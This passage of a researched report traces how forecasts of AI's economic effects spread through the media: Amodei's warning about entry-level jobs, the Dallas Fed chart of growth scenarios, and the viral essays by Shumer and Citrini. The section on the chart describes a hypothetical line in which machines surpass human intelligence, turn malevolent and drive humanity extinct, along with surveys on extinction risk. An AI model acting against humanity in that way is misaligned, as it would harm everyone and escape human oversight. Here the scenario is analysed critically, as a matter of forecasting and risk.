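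The reporters listed cuts of 6,000 jobs at Microsoft, 1,500 at Walmart and 500 at the security company CrowdStrike as evidence that the change had begun. These total 8,000, less than a thousandth of the 10 million that even the lower unemployment figure implies. Only CrowdStrike's explanation, as quoted, mentions AI. The reporters also cited Anthropic's research on how people use Claude, which at that point showed AI mostly helping people do their jobs. They wrote that this would shift towards automation, and Amodei said it could happen in "as little as a couple of years or less".

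The reporters disclosed that managers at Axios, where VandeHei is chief executive, had to explain why AI couldn't do a job before filling it. The reporters were less careful with Amodei's proposal for a "token tax" of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models. The article says the tax could raise trillions of dollars, but doesn't say how long that would take. Raising even $2 trillion would require revenue of $67 trillion, more than twice what the American economy produces in a year.

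### From half to all

Other outlets reported the story within hours. In *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, Morris (2025) told *Fortune*'s readers that their fears about AI taking jobs were "absolutely correct", although the only news was that a chief executive shared them. Amodei spoke to CNN's Anderson Cooper the next day, and CNN published several versions of the story. Duffy's *Why this leading AI CEO is warning* was the most careful, keeping the word "could" and the full period, and quoting two outside experts. But CNN (2025) headlined a video clip from the same interview with the claim that AI could wipe out "all white collar entry level jobs".

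Trade publications worked from these reports. SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) correctly uses "could" in its first sentence but omits it from the headline. The headline of Becker's Hospital Review's *AI job disruption could lead to 20% unemployment in 5 years* gives only the highest unemployment figure and the longest timeframe, though the article gives the full timeframe of one to five years. By June, Thubron's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*, published on TechSpot, stated that the job losses "will lead to" 20% unemployment.

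| | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Period | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | could lose half | one to five years | 10–20% |
| Morris | could lose half | within five years | 10–20% |
| Duffy | could lose half | one to five years | up to 20% |
| CNN video headline | could lose all | – | – |
| SiliconANGLE headline | "set to" lose half | within five years | – |
| Becker's Hospital Review headline | – | five years | could reach 20% |
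| Thubron | could lose about half | next five years | will reach 20% |

Only one of these outlets included the most useful qualification. In *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's CNN interview*, Maruf reported that Amodei said he had no exact timeline for when AI would make these jobs obsolete. That is hard to reconcile with his forecast, since its timeline is the most quoted part after the 50% figure.

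Second-hand versions of Amodei's warning continued to circulate. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of young workers by three Stanford economists, cites Morris's article and its "within five years" for the claim. In June 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote that Amodei had warned AI "would eliminate more than 50%" of entry-level white-collar jobs, though his warning was that it "could" eliminate half.

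### Twenty unnamed chief executives

Axios returned to the subject later that week. Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* is a better-balanced article. It reports that many economists expected a milder effect, and that critics thought AI leaders had a vested interest in exaggerating. It also has two companies that had tried to replace workers and partly changed course. IBM had predicted in 2023 that AI would soon be able to replace around 8,000 jobs. Two years later it had replaced a couple of hundred people in human resources and hired more programmers and salespeople. The payments company Klarna had added human support staff because customers wanted them. (Axios first wrote that Klarna had rehired workers it had cut, and had to correct this.)

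But this article also says Amodei wanted the industry to stop "sugarcoating" the "white-collar bloodbath", which made the reporters' word part of his argument. Over a year later, *Fortune* was still writing about his "repeated warnings of an imminent white-collar bloodbath".

A few months after the interview, Axios presented the forecast as confirmed by others. In Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight*, VandeHei wrote that he and Allen had talked privately in one week with 20 chief executives, all of whom were reducing hiring plans "at the dawn of AI". "Don't trust us," he told readers, and pointed them to Amodei and other company heads. One was Jim Farley of Ford, who had said that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the U.S. VandeHei called this "almost the same thing" as Amodei's claim. Farley's claim is far larger, because it also covers workers above entry level,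 and he gave no date. Andy Jassy of Amazon was more specific, expecting a smaller corporate workforce within a few years, but declined to predict the exact net change.

Twenty executives saying the same thing is some evidence, since they decide whom to hire. But readers don't know who they were, how many people they employed or how far they had cut back, and a weak economy or high interest rates would also make them cautious. Their views may not be independent of the AI forecasts either. Axios had itself reported in May that AI leaders were promising machines that could replace office workers "any year now" and that chief executives were listening. If executives stop hiring because they have heard such forecasts, a reporter who treats their hiring plans as confirmation is partly counting the forecasts twice.

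VandeHei ended by conceding that all these executives might be wrong, then asked, "But what if they're right?" Amodei had asked his skeptics the same question in May. The question is a good argument for preparing, but it gives no reason to think the forecast is likely.

### What a chief executive knows and what he sells

Amodei is worth quoting because he sees new models before the public does and Anthropic has data on what millions of people do with Claude. He told CNN that about 60% of use was helping people with their work and 40% was doing the work for them, and that the second share was growing. Economists outside the company could not have measured these shares directly.

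His record also suggests a limit to this knowledge. He had projected that AI would write up to 90% of code by the end of 2025. *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn't coming for jobs* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this seems to have come true at Anthropic, but that the share at other software companies was between 25% and 40%. So Amodei was right about what the technology could do but overestimated how quickly other firms would use it that way. The jobs forecast depends on both, and especially on how quickly banks, law firms and insurers change.

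Critics question Amodei's reliability as a source because frightening claims sell AI. CNN's columnist compared him to the head of a soda company announcing that its soda was good enough to ruin the world economy, and noted that the interview came days after Anthropic released a major new model. Tracey Follows, a futurist whom Duffy consulted, thought he was partly telling the truth and partly managing Anthropic's reputation, since the company could later say it had warned everyone. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, called fear "the ultimate sales pitch". When Cooper raised the charge of "safety theater" in November 2025, Amodei answered, "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can" (quoted in Reason, 2025).

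A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false. AI companies also have a motive to play down job losses, because announcing that they may put millions of people out of work invites taxes and regulation. Amodei was himself proposing a tax on his industry. When he sounded more hopeful in 2026, critics attributed that to a commercial motive too.

The same caution applies to the executives who disagreed. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly every AI company and benefits most when as many firms as possible build AI without fearing its effects. In Paris in June 2025, he responded to the forecast by saying that he "pretty much disagree[d] with almost everything" Amodei says, and that companies hire more people when they become more productive. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything* (Nolan, 2025) also quotes him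 as saying Amodei believed "everyone will lose their jobs" and that only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei had said neither in the Axios interview, and Anthropic denied the second. By May 2026 Huang was calling the 50% figure "ridiculous". He blamed such predictions on chief executives with a "God complex" and, as Fortune (2026) reported, estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs.

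At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Kahn found few executives who shared Amodei's view. Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology services firm Cognizant, said it was hiring more graduates than ever because they learned to use AI quickly. Cognizant is only one company, though, and it makes its money helping others adopt AI.

### What the economists disagreed about

The usual economic objection is that the amount of work isn't fixed, so people replaced by machines find new jobs. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban pointed to the more than two million secretaries America once had. *Reason* used the example of farming, as Osborne and Frey had, but quoted an economist whose starting figure for agriculture's share of American workers, about 80%, was roughly double the true share.

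Anton Korinek, the economist who reviewed the growth models with Trammell, told Duffy much the same thing Kokotajlo had told Douthat, that this time machines will be able to do the new jobs too. He added that they will probably learn them faster than people. Whether he is right depends on how capable AI becomes. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* notes that even in Amodei's forecast, AI at first helps most workers, while employers hire fewer beginners. Many skeptical economists expect something similar for now. They disagree with Amodei about whether AI will then level off as a tool or keep improving until it can do essentially all paid work, and employment figures from the first phase can't settle that.

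Few of these arguments reached people who read only the headlines. In June 2026, the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* described a story of mass job destruction that had been everywhere a year earlier "except in academic economics", and attributed it partly to AI chief executives.

### Ninety percent of the job

Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words on the dangers of AI and what to do about them. Fortune (2026) noted that headlines "inevitably focused" on the jobs figure. He again gave a period of one to five years, which had meant 2026 to 2030 in May 2025 and now meant 2027 to 2031. A forecast is hard to prove wrong if its deadline moves later with each repetition, and the coverage didn't mention the change.

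In May 2026 he seemed to change his mind. On stage in New York with Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", which expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power.

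Whether this protects jobs depends on how much demand grows. Suppose ten lawyers handle 100 cases a year and AI starts doing 90% of the work on each case. The same ten lawyers can now handle 1,000. If lower prices raise demand to 1,000 cases, all ten keep their jobs. If demand rises to only 300, the firm needs three lawyers, even though the public is getting three times as much legal help.

In the *Fortune* article *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported the shift. In the same conversation, Amodei cautioned that AI was moving faster than all earlier technologies and might therefore cause a "big disruption". New demand takes time to appear, so the paradox helps the people affected less when change is faster. Lichtenberg suggested that either Amodei had learned something or talk of a bloodbath had become too damaging for a company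 with political and legal troubles.

Olson left out the caveat in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about* and preferred the second explanation. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had also said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Two months earlier Olson had called fear the ultimate sales pitch, and now she suspected optimism was a sales pitch too. Both suspicions may be correct, because the buyers had changed from businesses to pension funds and small investors. But if alarm and reassurance both count as marketing, knowing Amodei's motives doesn't help anyone judge what AI will do to jobs.

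The reassuring phase was short, and by June he was saying that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and asking governments to consider wage insurance and a universal basic income. Anthropic wrote in a policy paper that month that AI "may become a general substitute for human labor".

### Anthropic's economist finds no rise in unemployment

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, posted an essay on X arguing, based on 18 months of the company's research, that AI had not yet noticeably raised American unemployment. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, about the same as when Amodei gave the interview. Peregian Digital Hub's summary of the essay, *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), adds that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that workers weren't changing occupations any faster than before.

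McCrory's most direct test compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude with workers whose jobs contain few. If AI were putting people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the first group, but it hadn't. His explanation was essentially that human work remained a bottleneck. AI output, adjusted for quality, had grown by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, but Claude didn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's O\*NET database, so people still had to direct the work and catch mistakes. Labour productivity was growing by 2.0% a year, up from 1.6% before the pandemic. Amodei's scenario of 10% growth and 20% unemployment would require productivity to grow by about 14% a year.

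*Fortune* covered the essay as a clash between McCrory and his boss. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*, called it a "data-driven rebuttal" and concluded that the data undermined the size and timing of Amodei's forecast. That conclusion goes too far, because McCrory was describing the present, 14 months into a period that runs until May 2030, and Amodei had never said that unemployment had already risen. The data do count against the fast end of Amodei's range. So does McCrory's own forecast, which can be checked, as he did not expect AI to make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now". He also allowed that growth could still take off if AI began to automate innovation.

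The unemployment rate is a poor measure of the problem Amodei described. He was talking about entry-level jobs, and a graduate who never gets one may stay in a café job, go back to university or stop looking, and so not count as unemployed. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, but found it difficult to separate AI's effect from the effects of tighter monetary policy, remote work and the slowdown after the pandemic.

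The best-known evidence on this group comes from a study of payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for firm-wide shocks, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Unemployment among recent graduates also reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to SIEPR. These changes are serious for the people affected, and they are occurring in the group Amodei warned about, but they are well short of a loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

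### The missing 1.5 million

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a new nonprofit called RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported the estimate for Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*. Their second sentence was "AI may be to blame." Further down, they included the researchers' caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

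White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but most of the missing jobs were never created. The researchers' finding is roughly that companies are mostly hiring fewer people rather than laying them off. This fits the sequence in the original Axios article, where employers first stop opening new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and only later replace workers with machines.

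The size of the gap depends heavily on which trend the researchers extend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Burning Glass's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, found a shortfall twice as large. It used a somewhat different count of office industries and extended their 2015–2019 job growth of 1.9% a year. The longer period includes the financial crisis, which lowers the trend. Because the country has about 32 million white-collar jobs, a half-point change in the assumed annual growth rate moves the gap by about a million jobs over seven years.

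Levanon has a good answer to the theory that technology companies simply hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. The information sector, which includes much of the technology industry, accounts for less than a tenth of his gap, and the shortfall was still widening in early 2026. Output in these industries has also kept growing, which suggests that firms are managing with fewer people and not just losing business. But Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that employment in these industries peaked in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. AI can therefore hardly have started the decline, although it may explain why hiring hasn't recovered.

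Irwin and Brown identified RAISE US by its co-founder Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, but didn't mention its backers. The group aims to retrain workers whose jobs AI changes. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, had reported for the Associated Press in June that it was starting with more than $500 million and that its main partners included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. A reader weighing an AI company's warning against an outside study would want to know that the company supports one of the study's publishers, though this doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the researchers were open about other causes.

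Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs, that is about 4.5% of the number the trend implies across all levels of seniority. The figures for entry-level jobs are also smaller than the headline suggests. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3–8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. Unemployment would have to more than double by May 2030 to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range. Anyone will be able to check that forecast, but the claim about half of entry-level jobs will be harder to judge because neither Amodei nor Axios said which jobs they were counting.

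## The Dallas Fed chart of singularity and extinction

A chart of explosive growth from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the twelve regional banks in America's central banking system, circulated worldwide in the same period as Amodei's warning and *AI 2027*. It is the first chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a blog post dated 24 June 2025. The chart shows American output per person since 1870, followed by several possible futures up to 2050. In one, output per person rises explosively, and in another it falls to zero because humanity goes extinct.

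Mark Wynne, an associate director of the bank's research department, and Lillian Derr, a research analyst, wrote the article. Neither the article's title nor their earlier work suggests alarm. Three weeks before, they had published *Will AI replace your job? Perhaps not in the next decade* (Derr and Wynne, 2025).

### Four lines to 2050

American output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, through two world wars and the Great Depression. Wynne and Derr continued the chart beyond 2024 with four lines:

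- Orange: growth stays at its old rate.
- Green: AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for ten years.
- Red: in a "benign" singularity, machines get smarter at an increasing rate until they can produce everything and scarcity ends.
- Purple: machines overtake human intelligence and become malevolent, and humanity dies out.

Wynne and Derr used the orange line to show a future in which AI is the latest in a series of technologies that keep living standards rising at the usual pace. AI could be as important as electricity and the country would still follow that line, though readers could easily mistake it for a future in which AI has no effect.

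Wynne and Derr considered the green line "more reasonable" than the two extremes, for which they saw little empirical evidence. The 0.3 points came from economists at Goldman Sachs, whose estimates ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, with a median of 1.5. Wynne and Derr did not explain why they used the lowest figure, although they later wrote that the median would make "a remarkable impact".

The choice matters a good deal by 2050. Suppose the economy produces a round $80,000 per person in 2024, AI raises growth for the next ten years, and growth then returns to 1.9%:

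| AI's boost to annual growth | Output per person in 2050 | Gain over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | $130,500 | – |
| 0.2 points | $133,100 | 2% |
| 0.3 points | $134,400 | 3% |
| 1.5 points (Goldman's median) | $151,000 | 16% |
| 3.0 points (Goldman's highest) | $174,400 | 34% |

At 0.3 points the gain is a few thousand dollars each, which Wynne and Derr called "not trivial but not earth shattering either".

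### Two lines without a model

Wynne and Derr described both extreme lines as "hypothetical" and wrote that the future "could look something like" them. They gave no equation, growth rate or probability for either. In his newsletter post *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, the political scientist Sean Richey objected that the lines didn't come from "a model, a regression, or even a spreadsheet", and nothing in the article contradicts this. According to Richey, the lines turn sharply just after 2027, but the article's text mentions only "some finite point in the near future".

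The growth models behind the 30% forecasts can produce a curve much like the red one. A reader who doubts a model's curve can change its assumptions, such as how much people save or how hard new ideas are to find, and see how the curve changes. The red line can't be tested this way because it has no assumptions to change.

Another problem with the purple line is that output per person is output divided by population, which is undefined when no people are left. If machines kept producing while people died, output per person would rise at first. Anyone modeling extinction would have to account for that and decide whether what the machines made still counted as output. The line's fall to zero illustrates the general idea of extinction but does not estimate its effect on output per person.

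### From a blog post to "data"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared the chart, and by October 2025 the small website AIgazine was reporting that it had caught attention "across policy and investment circles". Clark's own forecast was much closer to the middle of the chart. According to the summary of *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, he predicted growth of 3–5%, not the 20–30% predicted by other technologists.

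AIgazine found it striking that the Fed was "openly modeling" both explosive growth and collapse, and told readers that "The Federal Reserve doesn't publish speculative fiction". Wynne and Derr had called takeover by malevolent machines a recurring theme in science fiction, but added that scientists took it seriously enough to call for guidelines.

John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* used the chart to open *Who's right about AI*, a column on why economists and technologists disagree. He wrote that central banks rarely "model the economic impact of human extinction", then reported the result, which is that GDP falls to nothing. This is a good joke about the chart, but "model" is the wrong word. Thornhill also called the green line the researchers' "central forecast", whereas they had offered it as a scenario that "might" be more reasonable. He named both researchers and reported that they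 saw little evidence for the extremes, so anyone who read past the opening got the main qualification.

The chart went viral again in spring 2026. In May the personal finance site Moneywise summed up its scenarios in a headline as "human extinction, infinite wealth or 0.3% faster productivity growth". The article, *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, was one of the more careful accounts. It quoted the disclaimer that the authors' views should not be attributed to the bank or the Federal Reserve System, and it noted that the chart omitted Goldman's median. But after correctly explaining that the chart used the bottom of Goldman's range, it said the chart leaned on the optimistic end. Despite the disclaimer, it ended by telling investors what "the Fed's own chart" meant for them.

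In June, the Chinese business site Huxiu republished a WeChat article about the chart. Its headline, *这可能是预测历史上最像三体的一幅图了* (2026), calls the chart possibly the most *Three-Body*-like in the history of forecasting, a reference to Liu Cixin's science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The article first attributed the chart to the *Financial Times*, then traced it to the Dallas Fed. It asked why the bank's economists would rather believe in human extinction than draw the middle line a little steeper, though they had written the opposite. It ended by calling the modest line a "placebo" for Wall Street and the bureaucrats and treating the extreme lines as the ones to worry about.

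A month later, Jim Reid, a senior Deutsche Bank economist who had already built a client note around the chart, cited it as evidence while discussing government debt. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI's productivity gains are years away*, reported in *Fortune* that Reid had pointed to "data" from the Dallas Fed showing three outcomes: a modest rise in GDP, skyrocketing productivity or human extinction. The only data on the chart end in 2024, however, and the article did not indicate how likely each outcome was.

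### Was the boost 0.2 or 0.3 points?

Reports also disagreed about the green line. Thornhill and AIgazine put growth with AI at 2.1% a year, 0.2 points above the trend, and Richey and Huxiu also gave the increase as 0.2 points. Moneywise described a rise from 1.9% to 2.1% as a boost of 0.3 points, although the difference is 0.2. It also mentioned that Wynne and Derr had revised the article in November 2025, so a reader could easily think they had changed the number.

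Wynne and Derr seem not to have changed the figure. A copy of their page saved in January 2026 has no revision note, and one from July 2026 has a note dated 10 November 2025. Both copies give 0.3 points, and the note says the revision added three linked references to earlier work. In any case, AIgazine had reported 2.1% in October, before the revision date.

The 2.1% probably comes from a label on the chart and may be a slip. Both figures could also be right, because the text refers to productivity and the chart shows output per person, which would rise more slowly than productivity if people worked fewer hours. Wynne and Derr don't mention adjusting for hours worked. The difference has little effect on their conclusion, since it changes the gain by 2050 from 3% to 2%.

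### How a chart hides the odds

A writer has to connect the possibilities in a sentence, where words such as "hypothetical" or "unlikely" fit naturally, and Wynne and Derr used such words in their article. Richey describes their chart as headed "AI Scenarios", with the extreme lines labeled "Singularity: Benign" and "Singularity: Extinction". Anyone who shared the chart without the article left out those qualifications.

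A line on a chart looks the same whether its author gives it a 60% chance or a 0.1% chance. Some central banks show likelihood in their inflation forecasts by drawing a fan, with darker shading for more likely outcomes. Wynne and Derr would have had to choose probabilities before they could do the same.

The two extreme scenarios also take up most of the chart. Output per person grows about thirtyfold along the trend between 1870 and 2050, and the 3% gap between the orange and green lines is hard to see on that scale. Huxiu joked that AI had lifted the line by a single pixel. This may be why Thornhill, Rogelberg and Huxiu all counted three futures when there were four. Because the two futures that the authors took most seriously look like one line, someone who assumed that each visible branch was equally likely would put the chance of a singularity at two in three, though the authors gave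 both singularity scenarios little weight.

These reactions suggest what people remembered, but they come from writers who chose the chart because it was strange. Ordinary readers may have been better or worse at ignoring the extremes.

The chart has no lines between the green one and the red one, though many forecasts fall there. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 published estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth, from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points to 30 points in Epoch AI's model. About half are close to 0.3 points or below it, so Wynne and Derr's choice was ordinary, but five others fall entirely between 0.3 and 3 points. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argued that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years but still suggested 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, for which the chart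 has no line.

The gap matters for government debt, which interests Reid. He said that the hopeful view was a "productivity miracle" that would let countries grow into their debts. On the green line, an economy 3% larger than expected would turn a debt of 100% of GDP into one of 97%. Goldman's highest estimate would bring it down to about 75%, before counting any extra tax revenue. That difference would matter a great deal to a finance ministry, but the chart's only hopeful line shows infinite wealth rather than a gain of that size. Reid also raised the possibility of a "damp squib", as Moneywise reported, in which the AI bubble bursts or slowly deflates and productivity barely rises.

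A Chicago Fed working paper on AI and growth gave a more informative range in 2026. Karger and colleagues asked five groups of people what they expected, and the median answer in each group was growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a typical medium-run forecast of 2.0% from government agencies and private forecasters. They asked separately what would happen if AI progress were "rapid", so readers could distinguish what people expected from what they thought would follow from rapid progress.

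### The case for drawing extinction

Leaving out the purple line would also have misled people by hiding a risk that many specialists think is real and discuss openly. Moneywise cited a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more. The survey records opinions, so it doesn't supply the empirical evidence that Wynne and Derr found lacking.

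Some economists start from the same two extremes, singularity and extinction. In *Existential risk from transformative AI*, Growiec argues that transformative AI will be a filter, after which civilisation "will either strongly accelerate its growth, or vanish". He expects such AI within one to four decades. He would presumably remove the two middle lines from Wynne and Derr's chart, but because the chart gives no probabilities, it is as consistent with his argument as with theirs.

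A low probability is also a poor reason to ignore extinction. The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh gave a lecture at the University of Tasmania in May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published online as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Economists usually value the future by adding up people's wellbeing year by year, with less weight on later years. Leigh multiplies each year's wellbeing by 1 if humanity is still alive and by 0 if it isn't. A depression lowers wellbeing for some years, but extinction reduces it to zero in every later year, so even a small chance of extinction can outweigh a likely but modest gain.

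What people pay for safety gives an estimate of how much avoiding a small risk is worth. If people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 0.1% risk of death, then at the same rate avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 each, more than the $80,000 that the economy in the table produces per person in a year. Spending can't eliminate the risk from AI, so the sensible amount to spend depends on how much it would reduce that risk. Leigh cites a calculation by Charles Jones in which the best amount is above 8% of GDP a year in the main case, even if the welfare of future generations is given no value.

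None of this required the Dallas Fed's name, and Richey mainly complained that a central bank should discipline cultural myths, not amplify them. Yet his headline, which included the words "Even the Fed", attributed the chart to the institution despite the disclaimer, as the other reports had. Such disclaimers are routine. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, includes a similar one alongside its less dramatic finding that AI's effect on productivity growth still appears small. A disclaimer at the bottom of an article has little effect when people share the chart without the article.

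More senior officials have speculated too. In February, Gioino (2026) reported in *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios* that Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve Board, had described possible futures for AI, including one with a large population of "unemployable" workers. Central banks also have good reasons to study disasters they don't expect. Every year the Fed tests whether large banks would survive a hypothetical severe recession. It publishes the assumed paths of unemployment and house prices and estimates each bank's losses.

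## Two viral essays and the stock market in February 2026

The best-known recession scenario of 2026 came from a financial newsletter. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known by the post's title, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028, after AI has wrecked the American economy. Citrini published it on Sunday 22 February. The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 821 points, and many reports blamed the memo. By then investors had been through three weeks of AI scares, and an essay comparing AI to the approach of Covid had appeared on tens of millions of screens.

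### "Much, much bigger than Covid"

Software shares began falling before either essay came out. Investors feared that companies would use new AI tools, above all Anthropic's Claude, instead of paying for software subscriptions. On 5 February, Ford and Reinicke (2026) wrote in Bloomberg's *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* that no AI sell-off since the release of ChatGPT quite compared with that week's.

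Four days later Matt Shumer, who runs a company that sells an AI writing tool, posted a 5,000-word essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on his blog. He put it on X on 10 February. VibeCodeHQ's *Matt Shumer's 'Something Big Is Happening' Went Viral* names the conservative commentator Matt Walsh and the *Washington Post* columnist Megan McArdle among the people who spread it. X's counter showed 73 million views by that Thursday morning, though *New York* magazine's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) called the counter "not-always-reliable". *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the count had reached 85 million by the end of the month. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so many fewer people will have read the whole essay.

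*Fortune* published a shorter version on 11 February as *Something big is happening in AI*. In it, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas and everyone else thought they were overreacting. He believed AI was at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid".

His main evidence was his own job. He described telling an AI what app he wanted, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to finished work that needed no corrections. He wrote that AI would change law, finance, medicine and other office work in the same way, and that the people building it expected this within one to five years. But software is unusually easy to automate because an AI can run a program to see whether it works, while a mistake in a contract may stay hidden until the parties go to court.

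The pandemic is also a poor guide to how fast AI will spread because, unlike a virus, AI spreads when companies decide to buy it and reorganise their work around it. The comparison works better as a warning that most people weren't paying attention.

Shumer also wrote that Amodei had predicted AI "will eliminate" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but Amodei had warned only that it "could". Shumer cited the $1 trillion fall in software shares as a sign of what was coming. The fall showed that investors were afraid, and his essay frightened more people by using it as evidence.

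On 20 February, *Fortune* ran *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer's essay by two writers on technology policy, Chilson and Frazier (2026). They agreed that AI could finish long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and its other conclusions "irresponsible". In *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, a newsletter from the technology site The Information, Brown read the essay as a call to adopt AI faster. Much of it is practical advice: Shumer tells readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, use it for an hour a day, build up savings, and follow him on X to learn which model is best. The advice is reasonable, but it also serves Shumer's interests, since he sells AI tools and invests in AI companies.

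### A memo from June 2028

James van Geelen, a former paramedic, founded Citrini in 2023 and writes the most popular finance newsletter on the platform Substack. The idea for the memo came from Alap Shah, the chief investment officer of Lotus Technology Management. Like *AI 2027*, it is a story told from the future, with invented news headlines about real companies. Events unfold as follows:

- During 2026, companies replace office workers with AI agents. Profits rise, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, approaches 8,000, and firms spend the savings on more AI.
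- In autumn 2026, the trouble reaches software companies that charge per user. A client that cuts 15% of its staff cancels 15% of its licences, so the software companies cut their own staff and buy AI as well.
- In early 2027, AI agents start shopping on people's behalf. They always pick the cheapest delivery app or insurer and avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments, which ruins businesses that depended on customers' habits.
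- By spring 2027, laid-off professionals are spending less, those still in work are saving in case they are next, and the economy is in recession.
- From summer 2027, software companies default on their loans, and in November the stock market crashes.
- In June 2028, unemployment reaches 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak.

Citrini argues that a slump would not slow the spread of AI or the layoffs that come with it. Companies usually invest less when they sell less, but Citrini says they pay for AI with money saved on wages. In its example, a company that spent $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The combined cost has fallen by 14%, so a company short of money has more reason to buy AI.

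In Citrini's memo, each round of layoffs makes the next one larger. Citrini calls this a "negative feedback loop", but it is positive feedback. As the financial blogger Mike Shedlock pointed out in MishTalk's *Fed's Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*, a negative feedback loop corrects itself, as a thermostat does.

Debt then turns the recession into a financial crisis. Private credit funds, which are investment funds that lend to companies as banks do, had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. The managers of those funds also own life insurers, which have put people's retirement savings into the same loans. When the loans go bad, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, so the insurers have to raise it or sell assets just when nobody wants to buy.

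Mortgages are the last stage of the scenario. Lichtenberg's end-of-month article in *Fortune* describes reliable borrowers defaulting and bringing down the $13 trillion mortgage market, but in the memo this hasn't happened by June 2028. At that point, missed payments are rising in a few expensive cities but are still well below their 2008 level. If the mortgage market does start to fail later that year, Citrini expects shares to fall about 57% from their peak.

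The scenario's 38% fall in the S&P 500 starts from a fictional peak of 8,000. It ends at about 4,960, which is 27% below the index's actual close on 23 February 2026. An investor reading the headlines that week could easily have overestimated how much of their savings the scenario wiped out.

### Ghost GDP

The memo's most quoted phrase is "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy". In Citrini's example, a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan. GDP still includes the output, but the chips don't spend money on things like lunch and rent, as office workers do.

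In the example of the company that buys AI, however, the $30 million a year that workers lose goes to others. AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the other $15 million becomes higher profits or lower prices. The effect on the economy depends on how much of this money the beneficiaries spend.

In the memo, workers' share of national income drops from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Suppose that workers spend 95% of what they earn and the owners of companies spend 50%. Moving ten points of income from workers to owners then reduces consumer spending by

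10 × (0.95 − 0.50) = 4.5% of GDP.

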